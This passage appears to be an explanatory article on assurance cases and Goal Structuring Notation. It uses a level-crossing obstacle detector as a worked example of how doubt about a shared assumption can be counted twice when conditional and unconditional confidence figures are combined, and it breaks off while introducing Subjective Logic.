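# Conditional and unconditional confidence in assurance arguments, and the risk of counting an assumption twice

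## Assurance arguments, their assumptions and the two ways to state confidence

An assurance argument is a structured set of claims, reasoning steps and evidence meant to justify belief in one top claim about a system, such as that a signalling system is safe to operate or that a hospital network will stay available. The whole document is called an assurance case, or a safety case when the top claim concerns safety. According to *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), from the Assurance Case Working Group of the SCSC, a British professional network for safety engineers, the readers of an assurance case are the people who build, run and regulate the system, and sometimes the members of the public who live with the risk. They use it to decide whether to put the system into service, change it or retire it.

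The international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-1, *Systems and software engineering* (2025), defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim holds or will hold. It defines a claim as a true-or-false statement that applies "under stated conditions". An argument can therefore have faultless logic and still fail to establish its conclusion if one of the conditions is false.

### How engineers draw an argument

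The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which began at the University of York in the early 1990s, is a popular way to set out such an argument with boxes and arrows. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) currently defines it. The table's examples come from a diagram about the safety of a control system, which Graydon's *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context and Its Role in Assurance Argument* (2014) reproduces from an earlier edition of the standard.

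| Element | Shape | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim | The control system is acceptably safe to operate |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | The reasoning that joins a goal to the goals beneath it | Argue over each identified hazard |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to an item of evidence | Formal verification |
| Context | Rounded rectangle | A definition, a limit of scope or a pointer to such information | Definition of the control system |
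| Assumption | Oval marked "A" | A statement that the author relies on without proving it | The list of hazards is complete |

Two kinds of arrow join the elements. A "supported by" arrow has a solid head and runs from a goal down to the strategy, further goals or solution that supports it. An "in context of" arrow has a hollow head and runs from a goal or strategy to the contexts and assumptions that apply to it. The arrows may not form a loop, because a goal would then support itself. An element may have several parents.

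In the control-system diagram, the top goal depends on two others, one about hazards and one about the software. The strategy beneath the hazard goal divides it into three: hazard H1 no longer exists, hazard H2 has a probability below one in a million per year, and hazard H3 has one below one in a thousand. Formal verification, a mathematical proof about the design, supports the goal about H1. If the analysts overlooked a fourth hazard, all three goals could be true while the system is dangerous. Only the oval about the list of hazards records that possibility.

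In GSN, the entire argument beneath a goal inherits any assumption attached to that goal, so the author need not draw the assumption's oval again lower down. This keeps the diagram readable, but an engineer working on a lower branch may never see the assumption that branch depends on.

### Confidence as a probability

The boxes hold statements that are true or false, and GSN has no rule for recording how sure anyone is of them. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) gives the example "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". A regulator who reads that statement also needs to know how likely it is to be true.

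Confidence in a claim is usually measured as a subjective probability. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) define it as the assessor's own estimate of the probability that the claim is true, and doubt as one minus that number. The estimate is a judgement, and competent people differ. In *Confidence*, Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) asked twelve European experts to judge how often a safety function would fail on demand. Three gave it a very high failure rate, while the others were about 90% confident that it would fail less than once in 100 demands.

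Some safety engineers distrust such numbers because they suggest more precision than anyone has. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that this is a danger and cite the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, where managers relied on numerical risk estimates while engineers were seriously worried about the seals in cold weather. But words can also be misread. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, decision-makers interpreted "fair chance" in different ways.

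A claim may itself contain a probability, which is easy to confuse with confidence in the claim. If an assessor is 99% sure that a system fails less than once in 1,000 demands, the failure rate is part of the claim and the 99% is the assessor's confidence in it. When the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain was licensed in the early 1990s, only the failure rate was on record. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues recount in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that the software in its main protection system was originally required to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this strongly enough. A review of the whole plant found that one failure in 1,000 would be enough, and the regulators accepted the system on that basis. Nobody had a clear answer to how confident the assessor was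 in the new figure, or how confident the regulator needed to be.

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another is true. Suppose a backup generator starts nine times in ten when its tank is full and never when the tank is empty. The probability that it starts, given a full tank, is 0.9, even if nobody has checked the tank.

Two events are independent if learning about one gives no reason to change the probability of the other. Suppose a second generator of the same kind shares the first one's tank. If the tank is known to be full and the machines have nothing else in common, the probability that both start is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. If the tank is as likely to be empty as full, the probability that the second generator starts is 0.45, but this rises to 0.9 once the first has started, because the tank must have fuel in it. The generators are therefore independent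 given the state of the tank, but strongly dependent when it is unknown.

Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, distinguish statistical independence from evidential independence. Two assessments are evidentially independent if they draw on information that does not overlap. Two inspectors' assessments are not evidentially independent if both rely on the same fuel gauge, however carefully each inspector reads it.

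### Why almost every claim carries an assumption

Even very simple evidence depends on assumptions that it does not establish. Bishop and colleagues consider a system that acts only on demand, such as a reactor's protection system, and suppose that it handles 4,602 test demands without a failure. An assessor can then be 99% confident that its probability of failure on demand is below 1 in 1,000. A system that failed with probability exactly 1 in 1,000 would get through 4,602 independent demands with probability 0.999^4602, or about 0.01, and a less reliable system would be less likely to do so. An assessor who began by treating every failure probability as equally likely would be left with about 0.01 of doubt that the true probability is below 1 in 1,000.

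The 99% confidence depends on the assumption that the test oracle is perfect. The oracle is the person or program that decides whether each response was correct, and a perfect one reports a failure exactly when one occurs. Suppose instead that the oracle misses half of all failures at random. A system that fails once in 1,000 demands then passes the whole test with probability 0.9995^4602, or about 0.10, which is ten times the probability with a perfect oracle.

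It also depends on the assumption that the test cases are representative, meaning that each kind of demand is as likely to come up in the test as in operation. Suppose the testers left out one rare kind, which makes up 2 in every 1,000 real demands, and the system always fails on that kind but handles everything else correctly. It will pass all 4,602 tests, and would pass four million chosen the same way, but in service it will fail at twice the rate the claim allows.

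More testing therefore reduces only one sort of doubt. If both assumptions hold, the remaining doubt comes from the limited number of demands and shrinks by a calculable amount as that number grows. Doubt about the assumptions is harder to quantify and, as Bishop and colleagues acknowledge, likely to need expert judgement. Their 99% figure is conditional on both assumptions, though people seldom state that condition beside it.

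An author can try to remove an assumption by turning it into a goal and supporting it. For example, testers might compare their test cases with a log of real demands. But they would then have to assume that the log is complete and that next year's demands will resemble last year's. Bloomfield and colleagues say that confidence depends on the truth of the assumptions, the correctness of the reasoning and the strength of the evidence, and that evidence can rarely remove all doubt. The one possible exception they give is exhaustive testing in some specialised situations, which they think is very rare.

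The reasoning steps have conditions too. Assurance 2.0, the method Bloomfield and Rushby use, records these in side-claims, which state what must be true for a step to be sound, such as that a model is faithful to the system or that a list is complete. In their experience, these conditions are often the main source of the remaining doubt. Where an argument ends in an unsupported assumption, they have the assessors or other experts estimate the probability that it is true.

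### One assumption beneath two claims

Suppose a railway wants to install an obstacle detector at a level crossing. The top goal is that the detector is fit for service there, and the strategy is to argue separately about missed obstacles and false alarms. Both parts use recordings from a test campaign, and both depend on those recordings resembling the real crossing.

| Element | Statement | Assessor's confidence |
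|---|---|---|
| Assumption A | The test data represent the conditions of use | 0.9 |
| Goal G1 | The detector misses few enough obstacles | 0.95 if A holds, 0 if A fails |
| Goal G2 | The detector raises few enough false alarms | 0.95 if A holds, 0 if A fails |

In the diagram, the top goal is a rectangle at the head of the page. A solid-headed arrow leads down from it to the strategy, and two more lead from the strategy to the rectangles G1 and G2, which are side by side. A circle under each of these rectangles refers to a test report. A single oval, A, is between G1 and G2, and a hollow-headed arrow runs from each of them to A.

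G1 and G2 are independent once the assessor knows whether A is true, just as the generators are once somebody has checked the tank. Until then they are dependent, because if the detector missed many obstacles in service, the assessor would have reason to suspect the recordings, and so to doubt the claim about false alarms as well.

Assigning zero is cautious, because the detector may still work even if the recordings are unrepresentative. The assessor has only lost the grounds for believing that it does. Zero also keeps the arithmetic simple. Herd and colleagues make a similar choice in their worked example, where they assign full disbelief to a conclusion whenever the premise supporting it is false.

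Imagine 1,000 projects about which an assessor would hold exactly these beliefs. The data are representative in 900 of them, and in 95% of those, or 855, the detector misses few enough obstacles. In the other 100, it always misses too many. These beliefs give two correct figures for the assessor's confidence in G1. The conditional confidence, which assumes that A holds, is 855 in 900, or 0.95. The unconditional confidence, which averages over whether A holds, is 855 in 1,000, or 0.855.

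An engineer who passes 0.95 up to the top goal must include the condition "if A holds", or the manager who reads it will think the assessor is surer than she is. The engineer can omit the condition when passing up 0.855, because that number already accounts for the doubt about A. But a colleague higher up who sees the oval for A in the diagram, and doesn't know how the engineer arrived at 0.855, may well reduce it for the same doubt again.

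Herd and colleagues named these two treatments. Under the conditional interpretation, the claim stays in the form "G1, given A", and every claim above it is also conditional on A and on any further assumptions added along the way. Under the unconditional interpretation, the assessor averages over A at G1 and marks A as consumed there. They warn that a consumed assumption "should not be reapplied upstream", meaning nearer the top of the argument.

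Their worked example has a single assumption, beside the top goal, so no goal lies above it. The level crossing is harder because assumption A bears on two goals at the same level, G1 and G2. An engineer who averages over A once at each of these goals, and nowhere above them, still deducts the same doubt twice if she multiplies the two results as though they were independent.

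## Keeping a claim conditional: what the condition means and who settles it

An engineer who passes a confidence of 0.95 up to the top goal on the condition that A holds has not yet deducted anything for doubt about A, so that doubt cannot have been counted twice. Someone still has to settle whether A holds, and they must first recognise A as a statement to check. Assurance diagrams do not always make this easy.

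### Definitions, limits of scope and assumptions

Authors attach several kinds of context to a claim, but only an assumption is a condition that could turn out false. Each example below could accompany G1, the claim that the level-crossing detector misses few enough obstacles.

| Kind of context | Example | Effect on G1 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | An obstacle is any object more than 30 cm tall | Fixes what the claim means |
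| Limit of scope | Daylight only | Narrows the claim to certain cases |
| Assumption | The test data represent the conditions of use | Adds something that the claim relies on and that may be false |

Neither a definition nor a limit of scope can be false, but a definition can be a poor choice (a child lying on the track may be less than 30 cm tall), and a limit of scope can make a claim useless. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group gives the example "The system is safe on Tuesdays", which may be true but is no basis for approving the system.

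Limiting a claim's scope also tends to introduce an assumption. If G1 covers only daylight, the railway can rely on it only if staff never use the detector at night. That is a factual assumption about what staff will do, and it may be false.

Authors sometimes put an assumption in one of GSN's context boxes instead of an oval. The working group's guidance includes a faulty diagram in which the statement "System X has no common mode failures" appears in a context box beside a claim that the system fails less than once in a million years. A common-mode failure is a single fault that disables several parts at once. If the system has one, the claimed failure rate is probably wrong, so the statement belongs in an oval.

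Graydon found that careless authors are only part of the problem. He identified three ways to read the context box "Control System Definition", which stands beside the top goal in the control-system diagram. The author may be asserting that the system in operation matches the definition, which somebody would then have to check. The author may only be identifying which system the argument is about, which leaves nothing to check. Or the author may be pointing the reader to a document for details, in which case the effect on the argument depends on what the reader looks up. Tim Kelly, whose doctoral thesis is one of the first specifications of GSN, suggested a further reading to Graydon, in which the supporting goals inherit the understanding of "control system" that the box creates, and not the document itself.

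The GSN guidance of the time did not allow authors to use context to support a claim's validity, so a context box could not be read as making a claim. Yet Hawkins and colleagues needed that reading for a popular refinement of the notation, which separates the safety argument from the confidence argument. In their insulin-pump example, a list of credible hazards is the context for a strategy that deals with the hazards one at a time. The strategy works only if the list is complete. Graydon points out that no goal in the diagram asserts that the list is complete, so the context box must assert it.

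He then imagines two people who divide the review of a large argument. One examines the box that cites the hazard list, takes it as an explanation of the term, and sees nothing to check. The other examines the argument lower down, takes the same box as a claim that the list is fit for purpose, and assumes that a colleague has already confirmed it. Neither checks the list, so the system may go into service with a serious hazard that nobody has dealt with. A document about operating conditions can cause the same failure if one reader treats it as a limit on the argument's scope and another believes reviewers have confirmed that the system will operate under those conditions.

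Graydon's remedy is to use context boxes only to explain terms. Each box would have the form "term: explanation", and readers would judge the argument as if the explanation replaced the term wherever it appeared. An author could not give one term two explanations in the same part of the argument, or explain a term using the term itself. In his revised insulin-pump diagram, one context box only identifies the hazard log. The claim that the log is complete appears in a new goal, "Hazard log contains all credible hazards", which needs evidence like any other goal.

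The scheme makes diagrams wordier, which Graydon accepts for the sake of clarity. He also acknowledges that he had very few published examples to test whether it covers everything authors use context for. The GSN community has not adopted the scheme. SCSC's *GSN Metamodel Specification* (2021), a formal description of the notation's elements, still allows a context box to hold either a claim or a reference to a document. "The contractors for this project are BTR construction" is a claim, while "System design description (Ref Y)" is a reference. Readers therefore still have to check whether the content of each context box could be false.

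Calculating confidence requires statements that could be true or false, because only these can have a probability. We can ask how probable it is that the control system definition matches the installed system, but not how probable the definition itself is. Herd and colleagues assign numerical opinions to goals, evidence and assumptions because these have truth values. The UK Ministry of Defence requires authors to phrase assumptions as statements that are either true or false, such as "Component A has no critical failure modes".

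An assessor can therefore average over an assumption but not over a definition or a limit of scope. Definitions still affect the numbers indirectly. If "conditions of use" means the crossing in summer, the assessor may well give A a probability of 0.9. She should give A a much lower probability if the phrase means the crossing all year round and the test team made its recordings in June.

### Scope runs down the diagram and dependence runs up

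Under GSN's inheritance rule, an assumption attached to a goal applies to the whole argument beneath it. But if assumption A fails, G1 loses its support, and so does every claim above G1 that relies on it.

Suppose the engineer draws the oval for A beside G1. The test report beneath G1 inherits A, but the top goal does not, because it is above G1. Nothing drawn beside the top goal shows that it depends on A, so a manager who reads only the top of the page will miss the condition. Under the conditional interpretation, the author can prevent this only by repeating the condition at each level, up to "the detector is fit for service, given A".

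If the engineer instead moved the oval up to the top goal, the manager would see it, but every branch would inherit it, not only G1 and G2. A goal about the safety of the wiring would appear to depend on the test recordings, and an engineer who later revised A would have to check whether the wiring argument still held. Graydon prefers to state a premise only where a reasoning step needs it, because this makes changes and reviews simpler. This makes sense for the people who maintain an argument, but it leaves the manager more dependent on someone writing out the conditions.

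The difference between the two directions matters most when several teams write separate modules of one argument. Each module has a published interface, which lists the goals that other teams may rely on and the context in scope for each. An assumption attached further down a module is not in scope for a goal above it, so an author who follows the inheritance rule strictly could publish a goal and leave out a condition it depends on.

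The working group expects authors to check that two modules' contexts are compatible before joining them. In its example, one module needs a property to hold seven days a week, but the other establishes it only for Monday to Friday. The join is invalid even if the second module's argument is flawless. Some mismatches are harder to spot, such as a test computer whose processor runs at a different speed from the finished product's.

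### Two meanings of "if"

"The detector misses few enough obstacles if the test data are representative" can mean two different things, and each has its own probability. P(G1|A) is the assessor's confidence in G1 on the supposition that A is true. Logicians also use "if A then G1" as shorthand for "either A is false, or G1 is true", a form known as the material conditional. That statement is false only when A is true and G1 is false, so its probability is

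P(not A, or G1) = 1 − P(A) × (1 − P(G1|A)).

With the level-crossing figures, this comes to 1 − 0.9 × 0.05, or 0.955. That is close to 0.95, but the difference between the two readings grows as A becomes less credible. The table keeps P(G1|A) at 0.95 and is based, as before, on the assumption that the detector always misses too many obstacles when A fails.

| P(A) | P(G1 given A) | P(not A, or G1) | Adequate detectors in 1,000 projects |
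|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.955 | 855 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.975 | 475 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.995 | 95 |

In the bottom row, the test data are representative in only 100 projects, and the detector is inadequate in five of those. The material conditional is false in those five projects and true in the other 995, although 900 of the 995 have unrepresentative data and a detector that misses too many obstacles. Its probability has risen to 0.995 because the assumption now holds in so few projects.

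The material conditional is never less probable than P(G1|A), and it can mislead. A supplier might tell customers that it broke its promise in only five of 1,000 installations. This would be accurate but would hide the fact that 900 customers never met the conditions under which the promise applied. A fair record would count five failures in the 100 installations where the assumption held.

Logical arguments about assurance use the material conditional, which makes "if the side-claim holds, then if the supporting claims hold, so does the conclusion" equivalent to "if the side-claim and the supporting claims all hold, so does the conclusion". Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, point out that Bloomfield and Rushby rely on this equivalence to treat side-claims and supporting claims alike. This is harmless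 in a proof, where the author goes on to establish every premise, but dangerous when someone attaches a probability to the whole "if" statement and reports that probability as confidence in the conclusion.

### What builds up on the way to the top

A conditional figure can stay just as high at every level of an argument while its conditions become harder to meet. Suppose a top claim rests on ten independent assumptions, each with a 0.95 probability of holding. The probability that they all hold is 0.95^10, or about 0.60. A report to the board could then read "99% confident, subject to ten assumptions" when there is about a 40% chance that at least one assumption fails. If one does fail, the system may still be safe, but the 99% no longer applies. With twenty such assumptions, the probability that they all hold is only about 0.36.

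If the assumptions are not independent, the probability that all ten hold can be anywhere between 0.50 and 0.95. It is 0.95 if they all hold or fail together, for instance because the same site survey supports every one. It is 0.50 if no two can fail at once, since the ten 5% risks then add up. An assessor who knows only the individual probabilities cannot tell where in this range it falls.

Conditions can also contradict each other. Suppose the team that studied missed obstacles assumed that floodlights stay on all night, and the team that studied false alarms assumed that they stay off, because reflections trigger the alarm. Both assumptions may be reasonable, and both conditional claims may be correct. But no crossing can meet the conditions of the combined claim, "the detector is fit for service, given that the lights are on and that they are off". Its conditional probability is undefined,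 because calculating it would mean dividing by the probability that both conditions hold, which is zero. If the same claim is read as a material conditional, its probability is exactly 1.

Compatible conditions can still interfere with each other. Suppose one team reports P(G1|A) = 0.95 as before, while a different team reports P(G2|B) = 0.95, where B is the assumption that the railway will run the detector at low sensitivity. The two figures can be multiplied to give about 0.90 for both goals, given A and B, only if B makes no difference to G1 once A holds, A makes no difference to G2 once B holds, and the two goals are independent given both assumptions.

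Low sensitivity plainly affects whether obstacles are missed. Suppose the first team gave a 20% chance that the railway would choose that setting. It was 79% confident in G1 at low sensitivity and 99% confident otherwise, which averages to the 0.95 it reported. Once the combined claim takes B as given, only the 79% applies. The confidence in both goals is then 0.79 × 0.95, or about 0.75, even if nothing else goes wrong. Neither team made a mistake, but the person who joined the claims failed to ask the first team how its answer would change if B were true.

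### The supplier states the conditions and the integrator checks them

Discharging an assumption means establishing that it holds, by evidence, control or observation, so that the conditional confidence can be used directly. The author of the claim often cannot do this. For example, a company that sells the same detector to forty railways cannot inspect the crossings on all of them. Adelard, a British safety consultancy, advises authors that an explicit assumption can show where another party will deal with the matter.

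Contract-based design turns this division of work into a method. A contract pairs a set of assumptions about a component's surroundings with a guarantee about the component. In *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles*, McGeorge and Glomsrud (2024) apply this method to assurance arguments for DNV, a Norwegian assurance and certification company. For each component, one module contains the argument that the guarantee holds if the assumptions do. Separate modules show that each assumption follows from something else, such as another component's guarantee.

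Their worked example is a system with three components. The system's guarantee rests on two assumptions. One of the components guarantees the first, but nothing inside the system secures the second, so it remains a condition on the outside world. Discharging an assumption with another guarantee also brings in any doubt about that guarantee. If the company that supplies the crossing's floodlights is 97% confident that they will stay on, a claim that assumes working lights has only 97% confidence behind that condition.

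The method saves work when an engineer replaces a component. In the earlier version by Nešić and colleagues, a component's guarantee could support the system's guarantee directly, so replacing the component meant re-examining the entire system argument. McGeorge and Glomsrud put an assumption between the two guarantees. The argument in the system's module now depends only on that assumption, so the engineer has to redo only the short argument that the new component's guarantee satisfies it.

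ISO 26262, the international safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, formalizes this arrangement. It allows a supplier to develop a "safety element out of context", a part designed without any particular vehicle in mind. The standard, published as *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), includes a worked example for software. The chipmaker Renesas explains that customers can use such a part in different products if they can establish during integration that its assumptions are valid. The supplier lists the constraints and required checks in a safety manual, which the German electrical industry association ZVEI defines for this purpose in its *Best Practice Guideline*.

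Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues, in *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*, tried this with a software component that moves a construction machine's lifting arm to a preset position. They developed the component once for use in two machines. They distinguish strong contracts, whose assumptions every machine must satisfy, from weak contracts, which give additional guarantees only where further assumptions hold. For example, the accuracy of a positioning algorithm may depend on the machine's physical properties. A supplier can then offer a precise guarantee to some customers without making the component unusable for the rest.

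They describe three ways in which the integrator's check can fail:

- **The assumptions contradict each other.** The engineers must revise the contracts or choose another component.
- **The machine does not satisfy an assumption.** They can redesign the system, modify the component or replace it.
- **An assumption is missing.** They must add it to the contract, or write a new contract for the behaviour they have discovered.

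A missing assumption is the hardest to catch, because an integrator who checks every listed condition will not find one that nobody listed. In an example from Šljivo and colleagues, the timing guarantee for one component assumes a particular compiler configuration, while a related contract for another component does not mention the compiler. The engineers can notice the gap only because one contract mentions the compiler, and the check would have passed if both had left it out.

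### Conditions that change while the system runs

An integrator can settle a condition a single time only if the answer does not change afterwards. In a factory where robots and sensors regroup for each order, a condition that held in the morning may fail by the afternoon. Schneider and Trapp developed conditional safety certificates, or ConSerts, for such systems. Engineers work out the conditional argument in advance, and software checks the conditions during operation.

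*Overture*, an introduction from the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE, explains how engineers derive a certificate from an assurance case. They follow the argument down until they reach a condition of the form "if another system provides a service with the following properties". The first system's assurance case stops there, and the condition becomes a demand on the other system. Conditions that the first system can observe itself become runtime evidence. "And" and "or" gates connect the demands and the evidence to the guarantees.

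In one sample certificate, the guarantee "Distance is kept" depends on a measured distance of at most 50 metres, an approved setup, and a transmission delay of at most 5 milliseconds, which another system has to guarantee. When engineers connect the systems, a program checks whether the guarantees offered match those demanded. During operation, a monitor in each system keeps collecting evidence and determines which guarantees the system can give at that moment.

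The result is a yes or a no, without a probability. This suits a robot that has to decide whether to keep moving, but a "yes" is only as reliable as the sensors behind it. The monitor also takes a majority vote over recent readings, so that one faulty reading does not stop the machine. With the three-reading window the institute used in its benchmark, a new failure must show up in two readings before the monitor reacts. Some of the evidence does not come from measurements, such as a manual check or an assumption that the builders of the workspace followed a certain norm, and the monitor cannot check whether it is still true.

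### When an assumption may stand

Some assumptions are neither supported by strong evidence nor monitored. Hafver and colleagues, who also work mainly at DNV, propose a test for whether an assessor may still rely on such an assumption. Someone must have reliable means to enforce the assumption, or to detect its failure and take countermeasures. If the author cannot control it, it must be reasonable to demand that someone else do so.

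They apply the test to a machine-learning tool that looks for cracks in photographs, comparing the tool with an expert who inspects the structure close up. The argument assumes that the photographs cover at least the areas that the expert would have examined. The authors accept this assumption because the inspection team can control and check the coverage. They do not accept the assumption that experts see as much in photographs as on site, because experts might find more cracks in person and no one can ensure that they won't. The top claim remains "uncertain" until someone resolves that doubt.

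Unlike a bare probability, the test covers what anyone can do if the assumption is wrong. Its weakest part is that it lets people pass the demand to somebody else. A supplier can pass a condition to the integrator, who passes it to the operator, and each can meet the test on paper even though the operator's staff have never heard of the condition.

At the level crossing, the railway could enforce A by using the detector only in the kinds of weather that the recordings cover. This makes A more probable but narrows the scope of the claim, and somebody has to watch the crossing in other weather, such as snow. Alternatively, the railway could install a monitor that compares live images with the recordings and hands control to a signaller when they differ too much.

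Suppose the monitor detects 80% of the cases in which A fails and never raises a false alarm. In 1,000 projects, A holds in 900 and fails in 100, and the monitor catches 80 of those failures. It raises no alarm in the other 920 projects, and A holds in 900 of them, so the absence of an alarm raises the probability of A from 0.90 to about 0.98. An assessor who treats A as discharged and reports 0.95 without a condition is ignoring the 20 projects in 920 where A fails undetected. If that is too many for the decision, she has to keep the condition or include the remaining doubt in the number.

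## Turning a conditional claim into an unconditional one

Suppose an assessor cannot discharge A but wants to give managers a confidence figure for G1 that isn't conditional on A. She already has P(G1|A), which is 0.95. She also needs the probability that A holds, which is 0.9, and her confidence in G1 if A fails, which has so far been set to zero in the level-crossing example. Assurance arguments seldom include this last figure, and methods differ mainly in what they use in its place.

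### The law of total probability

Either A holds or it fails, so G1 can be true in only two ways: with A or without it. These cases cannot overlap, and their probabilities therefore add up:

P(G) = P(G and A) + P(G and not A).

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Applying this to each case gives

P(G) = P(A) × P(G|A) + P(not A) × P(G|not A).

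This is the law of total probability, which does not require G and A to be independent. For G1, it gives 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.855.

The result is a weighted average of two conditional confidences, so it always lies between them. Averaging over an assumption usually lowers confidence, but it can also raise it. Engineers sometimes assume the worst, for example that every obstacle on the track is dark and wet. When that assumption is false, the detector faces easier conditions than it did in the tests, so averaging over the assumption raises confidence.

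### The figure that authors leave out

P(G|not A) is hard to estimate because the engineers gathered their evidence for the case where A holds. The test report beneath G1 describes how the detector performed on the recordings. If the recordings do not resemble the crossing, the report is a poor guide to how the detector will perform there.

The table shows how much the choice matters for G1.

| Confidence in G1 if A fails | Reason for the choice | P(G1) |
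|---|---|---|
| 0 | Without A, the claim has no support | 0.855 |
| 0.5 | Ignorance counts as an even chance | 0.905 |
| 0.58 | Engineers estimate it from the ways A could fail | 0.913 |
| Unknown | Any value from 0 to 1 is possible | 0.855 to 0.955 |

Setting the last term to zero gives the lowest figure consistent with the other two numbers. Taken literally, it means that the detector is certain to be inadequate if the recordings are unrepresentative, which hardly anyone believes. A manager who reads 0.855 as a plain probability will conclude that the detector has a 14.5% chance of being inadequate, but ten of those percentage points come from the convention of using zero. Zero is also cautious only when the claim is good news. If the claim were "this crossing is dangerous", using zero would make the danger look less likely.

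The value of one half comes from a formula that Hafver and colleagues give in passing. They take a reasoning step that has a sub-argument and a side-claim, and write

P(conclusion) = P(sub-argument) × P(side-claim) + 0.5 × (1 − P(side-claim)).

With 0.95 for the sub-argument and A as the side-claim, the result is 0.855 + 0.05 = 0.905. They say the formula could show which uncertainties most influence a conclusion, but they warn against using it because the numbers may look more precise than the underlying knowledge justifies.

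Using a probability of one half to represent ignorance can also imply a strong opinion. Suppose the assessor has no idea how many obstacles the detector will miss if A fails. She might give a probability of one half to each of two claims, "it misses fewer than 1 in 100" and "it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000". Together these imply that she is certain the true rate does not lie between the two, although she has no basis for ruling out that range.

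The third row takes more work. Suppose the engineers think A could fail in two ways. In 60% of the cases where A fails, the camera at the crossing is mounted lower than the one used for the recordings, and they are 90% confident that G1 would still hold. In the other 40%, the crossing gets heavy snow, and they are only 10% confident. Their confidence in G1 if A fails is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 0.58. This figure is only as reliable as their list of failures, and a team that thinks only of mild ones will get a figure that is too high.

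If an assessor leaves the figure unknown, the result is a range whose width is always P(not A), here 0.1. Setting the unknown figure to one gives the upper end, 0.955, which is the probability of the material conditional.

The range shows whether the missing figure matters. If the railway requires 0.85, the detector passes whatever the figure is, and if it requires 0.96, the detector fails. If it requires 0.90, the detector passes only if confidence in G1 without A is at least 0.45, because 0.855 + 0.1 × 0.45 is 0.90. The engineers may be able to say whether they are at least 45% confident that the detector would cope with unfamiliar conditions, even if they could not defend an exact number.

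### A third value instead of a number

Hafver and colleagues classify a claim as true, false or uncertain instead of assigning it a number. An assessor may call a claim true or false only if the knowledge behind it is strong. The evidence must point consistently in one direction, even after someone has looked for evidence to the contrary, and its interpretation must be uncontroversial. Its source must be trustworthy or independently checked. The methods must either be recognised and correctly applied, or have been found appropriate by independent experts. A claim that doesn't meet these criteria is uncertain, unless it passes their test for an acceptable assumption.

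Values then pass up the argument by fixed rules. If a conclusion needs two claims to be true, it is false when either claim is false, and uncertain when neither is false but at least one is uncertain. If a conclusion depends on a side-claim, it takes the value of the sub-argument when the side-claim is true, and is uncertain when the side-claim is false or uncertain.

| Sub-argument | Side-claim | Result if both are treated as ordinary premises | Result under the side-claim rule |
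|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | True | True |
| False | True | False | False |
| True | Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| False | Uncertain | False | Uncertain |
| True | False | False | Uncertain |
| False | False | False | Uncertain |

The rule fits the level crossing well. If the recordings turn out to be unrepresentative, the reasoning from them fails, and the assessor is back where she was before the tests. Nobody has shown that the detector is inadequate, so the claim that it is adequate is better described as "uncertain" than as "false" or as having a probability of zero.

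However, if the assessor's knowledge of A is not strong enough, the rule labels G1 uncertain regardless of whether she would have given A a probability of 0.5 or 0.99. Hafver and colleagues accept this, because they think nobody should accept an argument with unresolved uncertainties, and the label shows the argument's author where to do more work. That advice is reasonable while there is still time to do the work, but it is little help to a railway that must choose between two imperfect detectors this month. Hafver and colleagues also say they have not yet tested the method on real cases.

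### Multiplying by the side-claim

Bloomfield and Rushby assign a number to each step. In their example, the conclusion is that a program contains no unreachable code, meaning instructions that should never run in service. Such code is hazardous because a fault may activate it with unpredictable results. The supporting claim is that the tests achieved a specified level of coverage, which is the extent to which they exercised the program. The side-claim is that the testers measured coverage on the machine instructions the computer runs rather than on the source code the programmers wrote.

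The probability that the supporting claim and the side-claim are both true is

P(side-claim) × P(supporting claim | side-claim).

Bloomfield and Rushby expect that the condition in the second factor will usually make no difference, so they replace that factor with unconditional confidence in the supporting claim. For example, how much of the program the tests covered is a separate question from which version the testers measured. Where the condition does make a difference, Bloomfield and Rushby tell the assessor to estimate the conditional confidence explicitly.

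A third factor is confidence in the inference from coverage to the absence of unreachable code. If confidence is 0.8 in the supporting claim, 0.9 in the side-claim and 0.95 in the inference, then confidence in the conclusion is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.684.

The supporting claim and the side-claim are both true with probability 0.72, and this calculation sets the missing term, which covers the remaining 0.28, to zero. But a program may be free of unreachable code even if the testers measured the wrong version of it. If the conclusion were true in all the remaining cases, confidence would be 0.684 + 0.28, or 0.964. The product, 0.684, is therefore the lower bound of a wide range.

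Another of their examples shows how far zero can be from what an assessor believes. She is 95% confident from testing that a program has no unreachable code, and 90% confident from static analysis, which examines the code without running it. If the two methods are independent, her doubts multiply to 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, so she is 99.5% confident in the conclusion. The side-claim is that the methods are diverse and independent. She is 90% confident of that, and multiplying 99.5% by 90% gives about 89.5%.

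In this calculation, the extra evidence leaves her less confident than she was with testing alone. Bloomfield and Rushby comment only that diversity adds little when confidence in the side-claim is low. If the methods overlap completely, she still has the 95% from testing. Putting 0.95 in the missing term instead of zero gives 0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95, or about 99%.

Zero confidence is a fair choice when a failed condition removes all the support for a claim, but here the failure removes only the extra confidence gained from having two methods.

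### Opinions, which keep the unknown part separate

A single probability cannot show how much evidence supports it. Jøsang's (2016) tutorial *Reasoning Under Uncertainty with Subjective Logic* contrasts the chance that a coin lands heads with the chance that Oswald killed Kennedy. Someone could put both at one half but be confident only in the figure for the coin.

Subjective Logic, which Jøsang developed, replaces the probability with an opinion. For a claim that is either true or false, an opinion has four parts:

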